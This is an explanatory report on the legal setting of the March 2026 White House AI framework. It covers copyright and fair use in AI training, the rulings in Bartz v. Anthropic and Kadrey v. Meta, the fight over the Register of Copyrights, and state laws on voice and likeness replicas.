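# Copyright, AI Training and Likeness Rights in the March 2026 White House AI Framework

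## The law on copying works and on imitating a person

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence: Legislative Recommendations* ("the framework"). Its section on creators concerns two bodies of American law. Copyright is federal law that governs the copying of works such as songs, books and films, and it is at issue when a company trains an AI model on them. The right of publicity governs commercial use of a person's name, voice or likeness, and it matters when someone uses a model to imitate a real person. It comes mostly from state law. The framework is advice to Congress and changed neither body of law.

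One example involves both copying and imitation. A company copies a singer's albums and uses them, along with many other recordings, to train a model that generates music. A user of that model later releases a new song, with new words and a new tune, in a clone of the singer's voice.

### What copyright covers and where training makes copies

Copyright protects original works of authorship once someone has recorded them in a tangible form. The owner has exclusive rights, including the rights to reproduce the work, distribute it, perform it publicly and adapt it. Each of the singer's tracks contains two works, the song (its words and music) and the sound recording, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Circular 56* describes as a recorded performance, often of another work. The two can have different owners, and the singer may own neither, since authors may sell their copyrights. Record companies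 often hold the rights in recordings.

To prove infringement, an owner must show a valid copyright and the copying of original parts of the work. The U.S. Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress on them, gives the fullest official account of how this applies to AI in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), released in a pre-publication version. The report's views do not bind the courts, but it traces the copying through the whole AI process.

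Developers make the first copies before training, when they download works, move them between storage systems, convert them to other formats and filter them into smaller sets. The Office considered that these steps "clearly implicate" the right of reproduction, and that a developer who deletes the files afterwards has still made the copies.

Training an AI model means adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, by running large amounts of text, images, sound or video through it. The developer copies the dataset to fast storage, and the system then makes temporary copies as it feeds the works to the model in batches. Whether those temporary copies count as copies under copyright law depends on how long they last. One appeals court found that software loaded into a computer's memory stayed there long enough to count, while another found that a television stream held in a buffer for 1.2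 seconds did not. The question may matter little, because the developer has already made many longer-lived copies.

It is harder to say whether the finished weights are themselves a copy of the singer's recordings. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, pointed out to the Office that the image model Stable Diffusion takes up about 4 gigabytes, while the smallest version of its training set takes up about 80,000, so the model cannot contain all of it. That is a good argument against treating the weights as a copy of the whole training set, but they could still contain copies of some works, and researchers have got models to produce near-identical versions of particular training images. In the Office's view, copying the weights may infringe the rights in one of the singer's tracks only if the model has memorized a substantial part of that track's protected expression.

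If the model produces output close to an existing track, that output probably infringes the track's copyright, however a court rules on the training.

Judges can treat these steps separately because fair use, the main defense to all of them, depends on the particular use of a work. The same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. After Google scanned millions of books to build a search engine, the appeals court treated the scanning, the search function, the display of short snippets and the distribution of digital copies as distinct uses. Rightsify, a music licensing company, argued to the Office that only the commercial model at the end should matter. The Office concluded that each use needs its own analysis, but that a court also has to consider what the copying was for, because hardly anyone compiles a dataset for its own sake.

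### The four fair use factors

Fair use allows some copying without the copyright owner's permission. Judges developed the doctrine, and Congress wrote it into section 107 of the Copyright Act in 1976, with four factors that a court must consider. Courts weigh the factors together on the facts of each case, and no factor counts for a fixed amount. The defendant, here the company, must prove that its use was fair.

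**Purpose and character of the use.** Most argument about this first factor concerns transformative use, meaning a use with a purpose or character different from the original's. The Supreme Court's main recent decision on this is *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Andy Warhol based a series of portraits of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and in 2016 the Warhol Foundation licensed one of them, *Orange Prince*, to Condé Nast for a commemorative magazine. The Court held, seven to two, that the first factor favored Goldsmith. Warhol had cropped, flattened and colored the image, but the foundation licensed it for substantially the same purpose as the photograph, to illustrate a magazine about Prince. A new meaning or message was not enough by itself to make the factor favor the foundation. Someone who copies for a similar purpose needs a further justification,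 such as a parodist's need to borrow from the work being parodied. The ruling was narrow, and the Court expressed no opinion on whether Warhol had been entitled to make, show or sell the original works, as the law firm Dorsey (2023) noted.

For training, this means looking at what the model is for. The U.S. Copyright Office thought that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied dataset will often be transformative, because translating emails or correcting grammar serves a very different purpose from a detective novel. But a developer that trains a model on recordings to generate new recordings is seeking the same listeners, and the Office called that kind of use "at best, modestly transformative". Training would have a stronger claim to being transformative if the same model were used to remove distortion from old recordings.

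AI companies had argued for a broader exemption. Google told the Copyright Office that training breaks works down to model language mathematically, a purpose unrelated to the expressive one for which people wrote them. Others compared training to human learning. The Office rejected both arguments as general rules. It reasoned that language models absorb how authors choose and arrange words, which is what expression consists of, and that wanting to learn doesn't entitle a student to copy every book in the library. This reasoning is convincing against a blanket exemption for training, but courts still have to decide how transformative a given model is.

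Commercial use weighs against the company, but it matters less the more transformative the use is. If the company knowingly took the singer's recordings from a pirate site, the Office would also count that against it, without treating it as decisive.

**Nature of the work.** Novels, films and music are closer to the core of what copyright protects than computer code or factual writing, so this factor favors the owners of the singer's recordings and songs. Prior publication helps the company a little. Several commenters told the Office that this factor rarely has much effect on the result.

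**Amount used.** Training generally uses whole works, which ordinarily counts against fair use. Courts have excused complete copies where the purpose required them. Google, for example, could not have offered full-text search of books it had only partly scanned. The National Music Publishers' Association replied that a music model is different because it needs no particular song, and extra songs only make it somewhat more competitive. The Office agreed that the case for using whole works is weaker than it was for book search, but accepted that training on whole works at very large scale appears practically necessary for many current models, and so could be reasonable where the purpose is transformative. Courts also look at how much of the copied material reaches the public. If the company's filters reliably stop the model from playing back the singer's tracks, the company's position improves.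 The parties often dispute how reliable such filters are.

The Supreme Court has twice called the **effect on the market** "undoubtedly the single most important element of fair use". A court considers the harm from the defendant's own conduct and the harm that would follow if everyone did the same. If users can get near-copies of the singer's tracks from the model, some will not buy the originals. Owners also claim lost license fees, and some argue for a contested theory called market dilution, which counts competition from large numbers of AI songs as harm even if none of them copies hers.

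There is also dispute over how far a finding on transformative use decides the whole case. Barton Beebe's study of opinions from 1978 to 2005, which the Office cites, found that all 13 appeals court opinions holding a use transformative also held it fair, as did 27 of 29 trial court opinions. Those opinions predate *Warhol*, and there have been exceptions since 2005. In 2018 an appeals court found that TVEyes, a service that made television broadcasts searchable and viewable, was at least somewhat transformative but still ruled against it. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argued in an October 2026 brief supporting the plaintiffs suing OpenAI that even a transformative purpose would not control the result.

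### Why copyright does not protect a voice or a face

A singer's recordings are works that copyright can protect, but her voice is not. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a case about an advertisement in which another performer imitated Bette Midler, a federal appeals court wrote that "a voice is not copyrightable." A voice is a personal attribute that exists apart from any recording of it, and the same reasoning applies to a face. The photographer usually owns the copyright in a portrait, but the person in it has no copyright in their own appearance.

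Congress went further for sound recordings. Under section 114(b) of the Copyright Act (official text on GovInfo), the owner of a recording has no claim against a new recording made entirely of independently produced sounds, even if those sounds "imitate or simulate" the original. According to the legislative notes to the section (reproduced by Counsel Stack), this holds even when one performer tries to copy another's performance as exactly as possible. Because all the sounds must be independently produced, the exemption does not cover an AI-generated song that contains a fragment of the singer's actual recording. It also does not cover the copies the company made for training, which are reproductions of the recordings themselves.

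In 2023, "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI-generated vocals imitating Drake and The Weeknd, drew over fifteen million views on social media before platforms took it down. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence Prompts Renewed Consideration of a Federal Right of Publicity* (2024), the alleged copyright violation that led YouTube to remove the song was an unlicensed sample of another recording, not the imitation of Drake's voice.

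### The right of publicity

The right of publicity, which covers a person's voice and face, grew out of privacy law. Privacy claims did not suit most celebrities, who generally wanted to be paid rather than left alone. In 1953, in *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum*, a federal appeals court recognized a separate right in the "publicity value" of a person's photograph and called it the right of publicity. Most states now have some form of it. If a manufacturer puts a famous athlete's face in a commercial without permission, the athlete can sue for damages and ask a court to stop the commercial.

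*Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1*, the U.S. Copyright Office's July 2024 study of digital replicas (realistic computer-generated imitations of an identifiable person's voice or appearance), describes how the right of publicity varies by state. Some states protect anything that calls a person to mind. Under California law, for example, Vanna White could sue over an advertisement showing a robot in a blonde wig and gown turning letters on a game-show set. Other states limit the right to certain groups, such as soldiers or the dead. Protection after death lasts 20 years in Virginia and 100 in Indiana, and in Tennessee it can last indefinitely if the holder keeps exploiting the right. Many laws cover only commercial uses, and several exempt news, satire or other expressive works to avoid conflict with the First Amendment. Alaska, Kansas, Maryland and North Carolina had no right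 of publicity when the Office wrote.

The cloned song may raise no copyright question for the singer, because its words and tune are new and its sound is an imitation. If the user had made the clone sing one of her existing songs, the owner of that song could complain of copying, but the owner of the recording still could not object to the imitation. The singer's own claim rests on publicity law, and its strength depends on where she can sue and what the user did. Her claim is easiest to make against an advertisement that uses her voice. It is harder to make against a song released for streaming in a state that limits the right to advertising, or in Ohio, which exempts musical works. The Congressional Research Service noted that state laws also differ on whether they cover an imitated voice or only the real one.

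Some uses may fall outside both copyright and publicity law. One is posting the cloned song without a commercial purpose in a state whose publicity law requires one. Another is making a song in the singer's general style, sung in a voice nobody would take for hers, because copyright does not protect style as such and the song does not use her identity. In each case the copies made in training can still be challenged, but only by whoever owns the recordings and songs.

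Other laws can fill part of the gap. A clone that misleads consumers into thinking the singer recommends a product may amount to false endorsement under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. The law professor Jennifer Rothman (2024) told a House subcommittee that unauthorized use of a person's voice or likeness is an old problem, and that state and federal laws already set strong limits on AI imitations. The U.S. Copyright Office reviewed much the same laws and concluded that a new federal statute is needed to address their gaps.

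### Preemption and the status of a recommendation

A federal statute would have to fit with existing state laws. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so it overrides conflicting state law, which is called preemption. Congress can also specify in a statute how far it preempts state law. Section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts state-law rights "equivalent to" those of a copyright owner, and courts have decided case by case whether that bars a publicity claim. The Congressional Research Service gives two examples. In 2017, one court held that section 301 barred college athletes from suing over the sale of photographs of them, while another allowed a sports announcer to sue over a clip of his voice in a video game commercial. By that logic, the singer probably could not use publicity law to stop a record company from selling recordings it owns, but she might be able to stop it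 from using her voice in an advertisement.

Because Congress chose in Section 114(b) to leave soundalike recordings outside copyright, a defendant could argue that states may not forbid them either. The U.S. Copyright Office therefore recommended that Congress state expressly that the section does not preempt laws against unauthorized voice replicas. It also wanted any new federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. Congress could instead replace the state rules altogether.

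Either course requires legislation. The president may recommend a bill, but both houses of Congress have to pass it, and it then becomes law only if the president signs it, the president lets it become law unsigned, or Congress overrides a veto. A recommendation like the framework cannot amend section 107, create a right against digital replicas or preempt a state law, and judges don't have to follow it. The White House can use it politically to show members of Congress what the president is likely to sign, and sponsors can build bills around its proposals. The White House can also use it to put the executive branch's reading of current law on record, and government lawyers can then argue for that reading in court.

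## Disputes over AI training up to March 2026

When the White House sent the framework to Congress, copyright owners had been suing AI companies over training for about three years. Visual artists sued the makers of several image generators in January 2023, and groups of authors sued OpenAI and Meta that summer. On 27 December 2023 *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to train models and that ChatGPT could reproduce some of them almost word for word. By May 2025 dozens of suits were pending, and courts had decided very little. A judge in Delaware had ruled against the developer in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* that February, but its product was a legal search tool that did not generate new text.

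### The Copyright Office's report of May 2025

The U.S. Copyright Office made the first official attempt at a general answer. It asked for public comments in August 2023 and received more than 10,000. It released its report on training as a "pre-publication version" on 9 May 2025, citing inquiries from Congress, and promised a final version soon with no substantive changes to the analysis.

According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the Office concluded that some training will qualify as fair use and some will not. It did not judge any pending case. It considered noncommercial research or analysis likely to be fair if users cannot reproduce the works. It saw fair use as least likely when a company copies expressive works from pirate sources to generate competing content, although it could reasonably have bought licenses. Most commercial models fall between these cases.

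Much of the difference between those cases lies in the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market. According to the law firm Cline Williams (2025), the Office recognized lost sales, market dilution and lost licensing opportunities as harms. The Office counted lost license fees wherever a licensing market exists or is likely to be feasible. It accepted that AI brings public benefits, but did not think they justified unlicensed use in those markets.

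Market dilution was the most contested of the three. The Office reasoned that models can produce works quickly enough and in large enough numbers to crowd out human works of the same kind. It added that imitating a creator's style could hurt that creator's market. Lowenstein Sandler expected technology companies to attack these passages, because neither idea appears in controlling case law or the statute's text. The Office conceded that it was going beyond existing cases, but argued that section 107 requires courts to consider the "effect" of a use on the market and does not limit the kinds of effect that count.

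According to the law firm Perkins Coie, however, the Office did not yet recommend that Congress create a statutory license, which would let developers use works for a fee set by law, or intervene in any other way.

### The attempt to remove the Register of Copyrights

Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, heads the Copyright Office, which is part of the Library of Congress. The Trump administration fired the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, the day before the report came out and reportedly fired Perlmutter the day after, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025). Representative Joe Morelle, a Democrat, said Perlmutter was fired for refusing to "rubber-stamp" Elon Musk's efforts to train AI on copyrighted works, and the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit thought this might be close to the truth. The timing makes the charge plausible but does not prove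 it, because Hayden was fired before the report came out, so the administration may have been taking control of the Library for other reasons.

By statute, the Librarian appoints the Register. Trump named Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, as acting Librarian, and Blanche named another Justice Department official, Paul Perkins, as acting Register. Perlmutter sued, arguing that the president had no power to remove her or to put his own officials in charge of the Library. In May and again in July 2025, Judge Timothy Kelly refused to protect her job while the case went on (Publishers Weekly, 2025).

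On 10 September 2025, a D.C. Circuit panel voted two to one in *Perlmutter v. Blanche* (2025) to bar the officials from interfering with Perlmutter's work as Register of Copyrights during her appeal. The majority regarded the Register as an adviser to Congress and compared her dismissal to a president "trying to fire a federal judge's law clerk". According to Bloomberg Government's *Fired Copyright Chief Temporarily Regains Job During Appeal*, Judge Justin Walker argued in dissent that the Library belongs to the executive branch when it regulates copyright, and that being unable to remove an officer harms the government more than losing the post harms the officer. The Justice Department made the same arguments in *Blanche v. Perlmutter* (2025), an emergency application to the Supreme Court that October.

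That application was still pending when the framework appeared, so Perlmutter was running the Office when the White House gave Congress its own reading of copyright law. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to let Trump remove her for now, a rare loss for the administration in such cases, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court says nation's top copyright official can keep job for now* (2026). The Court did not decide whether the dismissal was lawful. On 31 August Perlmutter asked the D.C. Circuit to overturn Judge Kelly's decision, relying on a recent Supreme Court ruling in favor of Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook (Robertson, 2026, *US copyright chief urges DC Circuit to halt her attempted firing*). The administration replied in the autumn that Cook's case does not help Perlmutter, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*. Perlmutter has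 stayed in office throughout the appeal.

The dispute also made the report's standing less certain. HHR Art Law (2025) wrote in July that the Office had still not issued the final version and that it was unclear how far the report would become the Office's policy. Neither of the judges who ruled on AI training in June 2025 cited the report.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Both judges sit on the federal trial court for the Northern District of California, and they ruled two days apart. Judge William Alsup ruled first, on 23 June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). The novelist Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson had sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

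In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic staff downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate collections, including at least five million from Library Genesis (LibGen). Later the company became uneasy about training on pirated books and hired Tom Turvey, a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey briefly approached publishers about licenses but let the talks lapse. Anthropic then spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often secondhand, and contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. The pirated files and the scans went into a central library that the company meant to keep "forever", and engineers drew selections from it to train particular models.

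Anthropic argued that all this copying had one purpose, training. Alsup disagreed and treated the training, the scanning and the pirated library as separate uses. Because Anthropic sought summary judgment, he had to accept the authors' version of any disputed facts. He therefore assumed that Anthropic had picked their books for the quality of the writing and that the finished models had memorized them.

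Even on those assumptions, Alsup found that the training was fair use. The authors had argued that training a model on books is like using books to teach a person to write, and that they should be able to forbid such training. Alsup accepted the comparison but wrote that readers, who may have to pay to get a book, do not pay again each time they remember it or draw on it in their own writing. He found the use highly transformative because the models learned from the books to produce different text. He also found it reasonable to use whole books, given the billions of words that a model needs. Anthropic could have trained without these particular books, but the same was true of almost any book in the set.

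This part of the ruling is limited because the authors did not allege that any infringing copy of their work had reached Claude's users, and Anthropic had placed filters between the models and the public. Alsup wrote that infringing outputs would have made it a different case.

The scanning was fair for the narrower reason that Anthropic had bought each printed copy and replaced it with a single digital one, which saved space and made the text searchable. Anthropic did not increase the total number of copies or give any to outsiders.

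Every fair use factor weighed against the pirated library. Anthropic had taken books that it could have bought, and it kept even those it had decided not to use for training. Alsup doubted that any company could justify downloading pirated copies of books available for purchase, even if it immediately used them for training and then deleted them. He did not need to decide that point, because Anthropic had kept its copies for general use. He ordered a trial over the library, and Anthropic settled in August 2025 for about $1.5 billion.

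### Kadrey v. Meta

In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI company on training, but spent much of his opinion explaining why other companies should expect to lose. The plaintiffs were thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz. Meta had trained its Llama models on books from LibGen and other "shadow libraries", sites that offer books and articles for free download whether or not copyright protects them. The company downloaded at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books.

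Meta had first tried to buy licenses, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million, but the talks went badly. Some publishers did not reply, and the rights to license books for training generally belonged to individual authors rather than publishers. No organization existed to license those rights collectively. In spring 2023, after the question was escalated to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the LibGen copies. It gave up on licensing after confirming that LibGen held most of the works the publishers could offer.

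Chhabria agreed with Alsup that this use was highly transformative. People read the plaintiffs' books for entertainment or education, while Llama edits emails, translates text and writes code. He also agreed that the third factor favored the company, since a model learns more from a whole book than from half of one. He thought the case depended on the fourth factor and considered three ways training might harm the market for a book.

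A model might reproduce a book it was trained on, but Llama could not do so to any useful extent. Even with prompts designed to extract training text, neither side's expert got Llama to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books.

Chhabria rejected the theory that AI training harms authors by depriving them of license fees for that training, calling it circular. Anyone who copies without paying has avoided a fee, so if that fee counted as harm, the fourth factor would favor the copyright owner in every case. Alsup had also refused to count lost license fees as harm. Both judges were less favorable to authors on this point than the Copyright Office was.

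The remaining theory was market dilution. Chhabria gave the example of a model trained on biographies, which could produce endless new ones. Readers would still want Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate*, but lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson would probably lose sales. He expected news articles, gardening guides and typical romance or spy novels to be more exposed than memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them. Among novelists, he worried less about Agatha Christie than about an unknown successor whom nobody would notice among thousands of AI-written mysteries.

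The plaintiffs had barely argued this theory, which was missing from their complaint and their motion for summary judgment. One of their experts mentioned reports of AI-written books flooding Amazon, but offered nothing on whether Llama could write such books, whether they competed with the plaintiffs' books, how many sales they took, or how much worse the problem was because Meta had trained on copyrighted books. Meta had the burden of proving fair use, and its expert found no visible effect on the plaintiffs' sales after the release of Llama 3. That evidence covered only a short period and did little to exclude later harm, but the plaintiffs had no data to counter it, so Chhabria granted Meta summary judgment.

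The judge wrote that the ruling did not establish that Meta's training was lawful. Because the case was not a class action, the ruling bound only these thirteen authors. Their separate claim that Meta had distributed their books remained pending. Meta had used file-sharing software that by default uploads parts of a file to other users while downloading it.

### How the judges differed over pirated copies

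The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) identified the treatment of piracy as one of the main differences between the rulings. Alsup treated downloading pirated books to build a library as a separate use, which a later transformative use could not excuse. Chhabria also considered downloading a distinct act, but one that a court had to judge by its ultimate purpose. For example, if a researcher downloaded books from a shadow library to write an article about shadow libraries, that would almost certainly be fair use. He wrote that calling the downloads piracy did not settle whether they were unlawful, because a court decides that by applying the fair use test.

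Different facts explain some of this. Anthropic kept a permanent library for any use that might arise, while the evidence showed that Meta downloaded its copies for training or to find out whether they would be useful for training. Chhabria might not have excused Anthropic's library either. But the judges would probably disagree about a company that downloads pirated books, trains on them and deletes them. Alsup strongly doubted that any company could defend this. Chhabria would want evidence that the downloads helped the pirate sites, for example by bringing them advertising revenue. The plaintiffs in the Meta case had none.

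### The argument over market dilution

Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed most sharply about the law on market dilution. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* had also warned of an explosion of competing works, and Alsup assumed that it would happen. He said it made no difference, because teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce one too, and the Copyright Act does not protect authors from competition. Chhabria called the analogy "inapt". He reasoned that a child who learns to write becomes one more writer, while a single person with a model can generate countless books with very little of the time and creativity they would otherwise take.

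The difference in scale is real, but it does not rebut the best argument for Alsup's position. Meta, a group of law professors and the copyright scholar Matthew Sag all argued that a model's outputs should count as market harm only if they infringe. Copyright gives a romance novelist control over her own text but not over the genre. Anyone may write another romance for the same readers, and copyright law is meant to encourage this. If a court counts sales lost to non-infringing romances, it lets the novelist use the fourth factor to suppress competition she could not stop by suing over the new books themselves. In their view, this holds even if a model floods the market, because each new book is still lawful.

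Alsup and Meta both cited *Sega v. Accolade*, a 1992 appeals court decision that supports this view. Accolade had copied Sega's code to learn how to make games that would run on Sega's console. The court ruled that the copying was fair use even though Accolade's games then competed with Sega's.

Chhabria replied that Accolade copied the code only to reach its functional parts, which copyright does not protect, whereas a language model writes better because of the expression itself, meaning the choice and order of words. He also argued that buying an AI-written romance instead of a human-written one is market substitution, which the Supreme Court has named as the harm that matters. Earlier courts had no reason to dwell on indirect competition of this kind, because one somewhat similar book rarely does another much damage and no earlier technology could produce millions of them.

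His reading of *Sega* is sound, but it shows only that the case does not settle the question. A better reply is that the novelist is suing because a company copied her whole book without permission, not because of the new romances, and the company needs fair use to excuse that copying. A schoolchild who reads a library book makes no copy and needs no excuse, so Alsup's comparison leaves out the act that the fourth factor is supposed to evaluate. Once a court looks at the effects of the copying, it is hard to see why section 107 would forbid it to consider lost sales.

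This reply means that authors must show that the copying caused the harm. Chhabria accepted that the right comparison is with a world in which models exist but were not trained on copyrighted books. If models trained on old and licensed texts could flood the market almost as well, the unlicensed copying has done little damage. There was evidence in *Kadrey* that books make models better at long and creative writing, but nobody had measured how that affects sales. A single author also faces the problem that removing her books from a training set of hundreds of thousands would hardly change the model. The fourth factor helps her because courts applying it consider what would happen if everyone behaved like the defendant.

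The dilution theory is a reasonable reading of the statute, but it still lacks both proof and precedent. It did not affect the outcome in *Kadrey*. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a website that follows AI copyright cases, described Chhabria's prediction that most training would prove illegal as dicta, remarks that were not necessary to the decision and do not bind later courts. Writers' groups did not all side with Chhabria. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* (2025) praised Alsup's analysis as "thoughtful and well-reasoned". The Justice Department later attacked the dilution theory in the litigation against OpenAI.

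### The administration's position before the framework

In February 2025, the Trump administration asked the public for comments on a planned AI Action Plan and listed intellectual property among the possible subjects. OpenAI, Google, the film studios' association and the book publishers' association all commented on copyright.

The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025, a month after the two rulings, and the plan contains no recommendation about training on copyrighted works. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* describes the plan as treating AI as a matter of national competitiveness and emphasizing innovation and infrastructure.

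Trump was more forthcoming in a speech in Washington the same day. He said that nobody could run a successful AI program if they had to pay for every book and article it learned from, and that China was not paying. He argued that a person who reads a book gains knowledge without breaking copyright law, and that AI should be able to do the same without thousands of contract negotiations. He accepted that copying or plagiarizing an article was different.

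This was a statement of policy with no legal force. Alsup had accepted its central comparison, between training and reading, a month earlier, but Chhabria and the Copyright Office had rejected it. The two cases offer mixed support for the practical claim. Meta did struggle to license books one publisher at a time. Anthropic told Alsup that the cost of making deals would exceed what the deals were worth, but he found that the evidence could support either side. Chhabria called it "nonsense" that having to pay would stop AI development. If books were as valuable for training as Meta said, he expected publishers to gather the necessary rights from authors and sell them in bulk.

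On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which is mainly about state laws. In it he objected to a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and called for one light national standard. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome laws and withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them.

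Section 8 commissioned the framework by directing Trump's AI adviser and his science adviser to draft a legislative recommendation for a uniform federal policy that would preempt conflicting state laws. The law firm Mayer Brown confirms that the framework stems from Section 8 in *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026).

The order's only reference to copyright is in its opening section, under which the national framework should ensure that "copyrights are respected", as well as protect children, prevent censorship and safeguard communities. The order does not address training, fair use, licensing or creators. An author could read the phrase as support for payment, and an AI company could agree to it while maintaining that training does not infringe copyright. The order's enforcement measures help neither, because they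 target state law and copyright is federal.

The order also does not mention voice or likeness, but its emphasis on preemption could affect protections for them, because the right of publicity comes mostly from state law. Section 8 directed the two officials not to propose preempting state AI laws on child safety, data centers (apart from general permitting rules) or state governments' own use of AI. It did not exempt publicity laws, although it left room to exempt "other topics as shall be determined".

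## Voice and likeness protection up to March 2026

The publicity laws that Executive Order 14365 left open to preemption were changing quickly. Tennessee, California and New York passed laws on AI replicas in 2024 and 2025, while Congress had legislated only on intimate images. Performers also won further protection in their union contracts.

### The Copyright Office's case for a federal law

About a thousand of the comments that the U.S. Copyright Office received on AI in 2023 dealt with imitations of people, and most of those called for a new federal law. The Office agreed in its July 2024 study of digital replicas. It pointed to harms beyond the music business. Fraudsters had imitated the executives and staff of a multinational firm on a video call and stolen $25.6 million. A robocall using a copy of President Biden's voice had discouraged people from voting in a primary. Some film projects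 had used digital extras in place of background actors. The Office also wanted to allow good uses. For example, the country singer Randy Travis, who has had limited speech since a stroke, used AI to release his first new song in over a decade.

Existing federal laws each covered a small part of voice and likeness misuse. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive commercial practices. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that cloned voices in common robocall scams were illegal, but it has no authority over most websites. A false endorsement claim under the Lanham Act requires proof that consumers are likely to be confused, and most federal courts also want evidence that consumers know who the person is. A little-known session singer would struggle to prove either. Some states allow a privacy claim for putting a person in a "false light", but the portrayal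 must be highly offensive, and New York and Texas do not recognize the claim.

The Office proposed a right that would be narrower than state publicity law in covering only replicas that are hard to tell from the real person, so the robot that evoked Vanna White would not count. The right would be broader in protecting everyone, famous or not, and in applying to noncommercial uses. People could license their replica rights but not sign them away outright, and online services could avoid liability by removing replicas after notice. Courts would weigh free speech case by case instead of applying a fixed list of exemptions.

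Liability would begin when someone distributes a replica, because making one in private may be harmless experimentation. The distributor would also have to know that it was a replica of a real person and that the person had not authorized it. National Public Radio wanted a stricter test that required intent to deceive. The Office replied that people can do harm without deceiving anyone, for instance by using a replica to ridicule someone or to profit from a popular singer's voice. This is a good answer, because a song openly labeled as an AI clone deceives nobody but can still take listeners from the singer.

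Commenters disagreed most clearly over whether protection should continue after death. The talent agency WME argued that unauthorized replicas threaten an estate's interest in an artist's legacy. The Motion Picture Association replied that the government has less reason to protect the dead, which makes a law covering them harder to defend under the First Amendment. Jennifer Rothman warned that studios might use replicas of long-dead stars instead of hiring new performers. The Copyright Office concluded that the law's main purposes did not require protection after death. It suggested that if Congress wanted such protection anyway, the initial term should be less than 20 years, and heirs might be allowed to extend it while they were still using the person's identity commercially.

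### What the states did

| Law | What it covers | Whom it protects | Consent required | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act (2024) | Advertising; knowingly making an unauthorized voice or likeness public; some cloning tools | Everyone, including the dead | The person's, a parent's for a minor, or the estate's | Court orders and money damages |
| California, AB 2602 (2024), and a similar New York law | Contract clauses that let a replica do a person's work | People who sell their services, such as actors | A specific description of the use, or negotiation by a lawyer or union | The clause is unenforceable |
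| California, AB 1836 (2024) | Replicas in audiovisual works and sound recordings | Dead people whose identity had commercial value, for 70 years | The heirs' or other rights holders' | $10,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater |
| New York, S8391 (2025) | Replicas in audiovisual works, recordings and live music | Dead performers domiciled in New York | The heirs' or other rights holders' | $2,000 or compensatory damages, whichever is greater, plus profits |
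| New York, S8420-A (2025) | Advertisements with synthetic performers | Viewers, by informing them | None, only disclosure | Civil penalty of $1,000, then $5,000 |

Tennessee's law is the broadest. Governor Bill Lee signed it on 21 March 2024, and the State of Tennessee's *Gov. Lee Signs ELVIS Act Into Law* (2024) credits the state's music industry with supporting more than 61,000 jobs. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *ELVIS Act (Tennessee)* (2024), defines a voice as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether real or simulated. It therefore clearly covers imitations, which is in doubt in some other states. Anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public, knowing that the person did not authorize it, is liable even if the use is not advertising.

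The singer from the earlier example would therefore have a much better claim in Tennessee than in Ohio. Someone who releases a new song in her cloned voice, knowing that she has not agreed, appears to violate the act. Her record company could also sue if it has an exclusive contract with her. This helps singers who cannot afford a lawsuit, but it also gives a company with its own interests a say in how her voice is protected.

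The act also covers anyone who distributes a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness, knowing that the person has not authorized it. That wording covers a voice model built to imitate one singer, but probably not a general music generator that can imitate many people. The exceptions include news, satire and criticism, but only "to the extent such use is protected by the First Amendment", so they give a satirist little certainty beyond what the Constitution already provides.

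A Tennessee performer can also transfer the whole right to someone else, which the Copyright Office wanted a federal law to prevent. The Right of Publicity Roadmap, a legal reference site, describes the Tennessee right as "freely assignable and licensable". After death, the right lasts at least ten years and continues until two years pass without commercial use. Keeping an old recording on sale counts as use, so the estate of a singer with a popular catalog may hold the right indefinitely.

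California began by regulating contracts. SAG-AFTRA, the union that represents screen actors and many recording artists, sponsored AB 2602, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, whose analysis describes actors signing away replica rights without fully understanding the consequences. Under the resulting rule, set out in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 927*, a clause is unenforceable only if it lets a replica do work the person would otherwise have done in person, it does not describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity, and the person had no lawyer or union negotiating replica terms in the way the statute requires.

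Because all three conditions must be met, an actor can still be bound by a vague clause if they had a lawyer, or by a specific clause even if they had no help. The law makes it harder to obtain consent through fine print, but a studio with more bargaining power can still make a replica clause a condition of the job. The law also gives actors no claim against a stranger who clones their voice without any contract. New York adopted nearly the same rule, set out in the New York State Senate's *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* (2025). New York's version applies to simulations that a layperson could not readily tell from the real voice or likeness.

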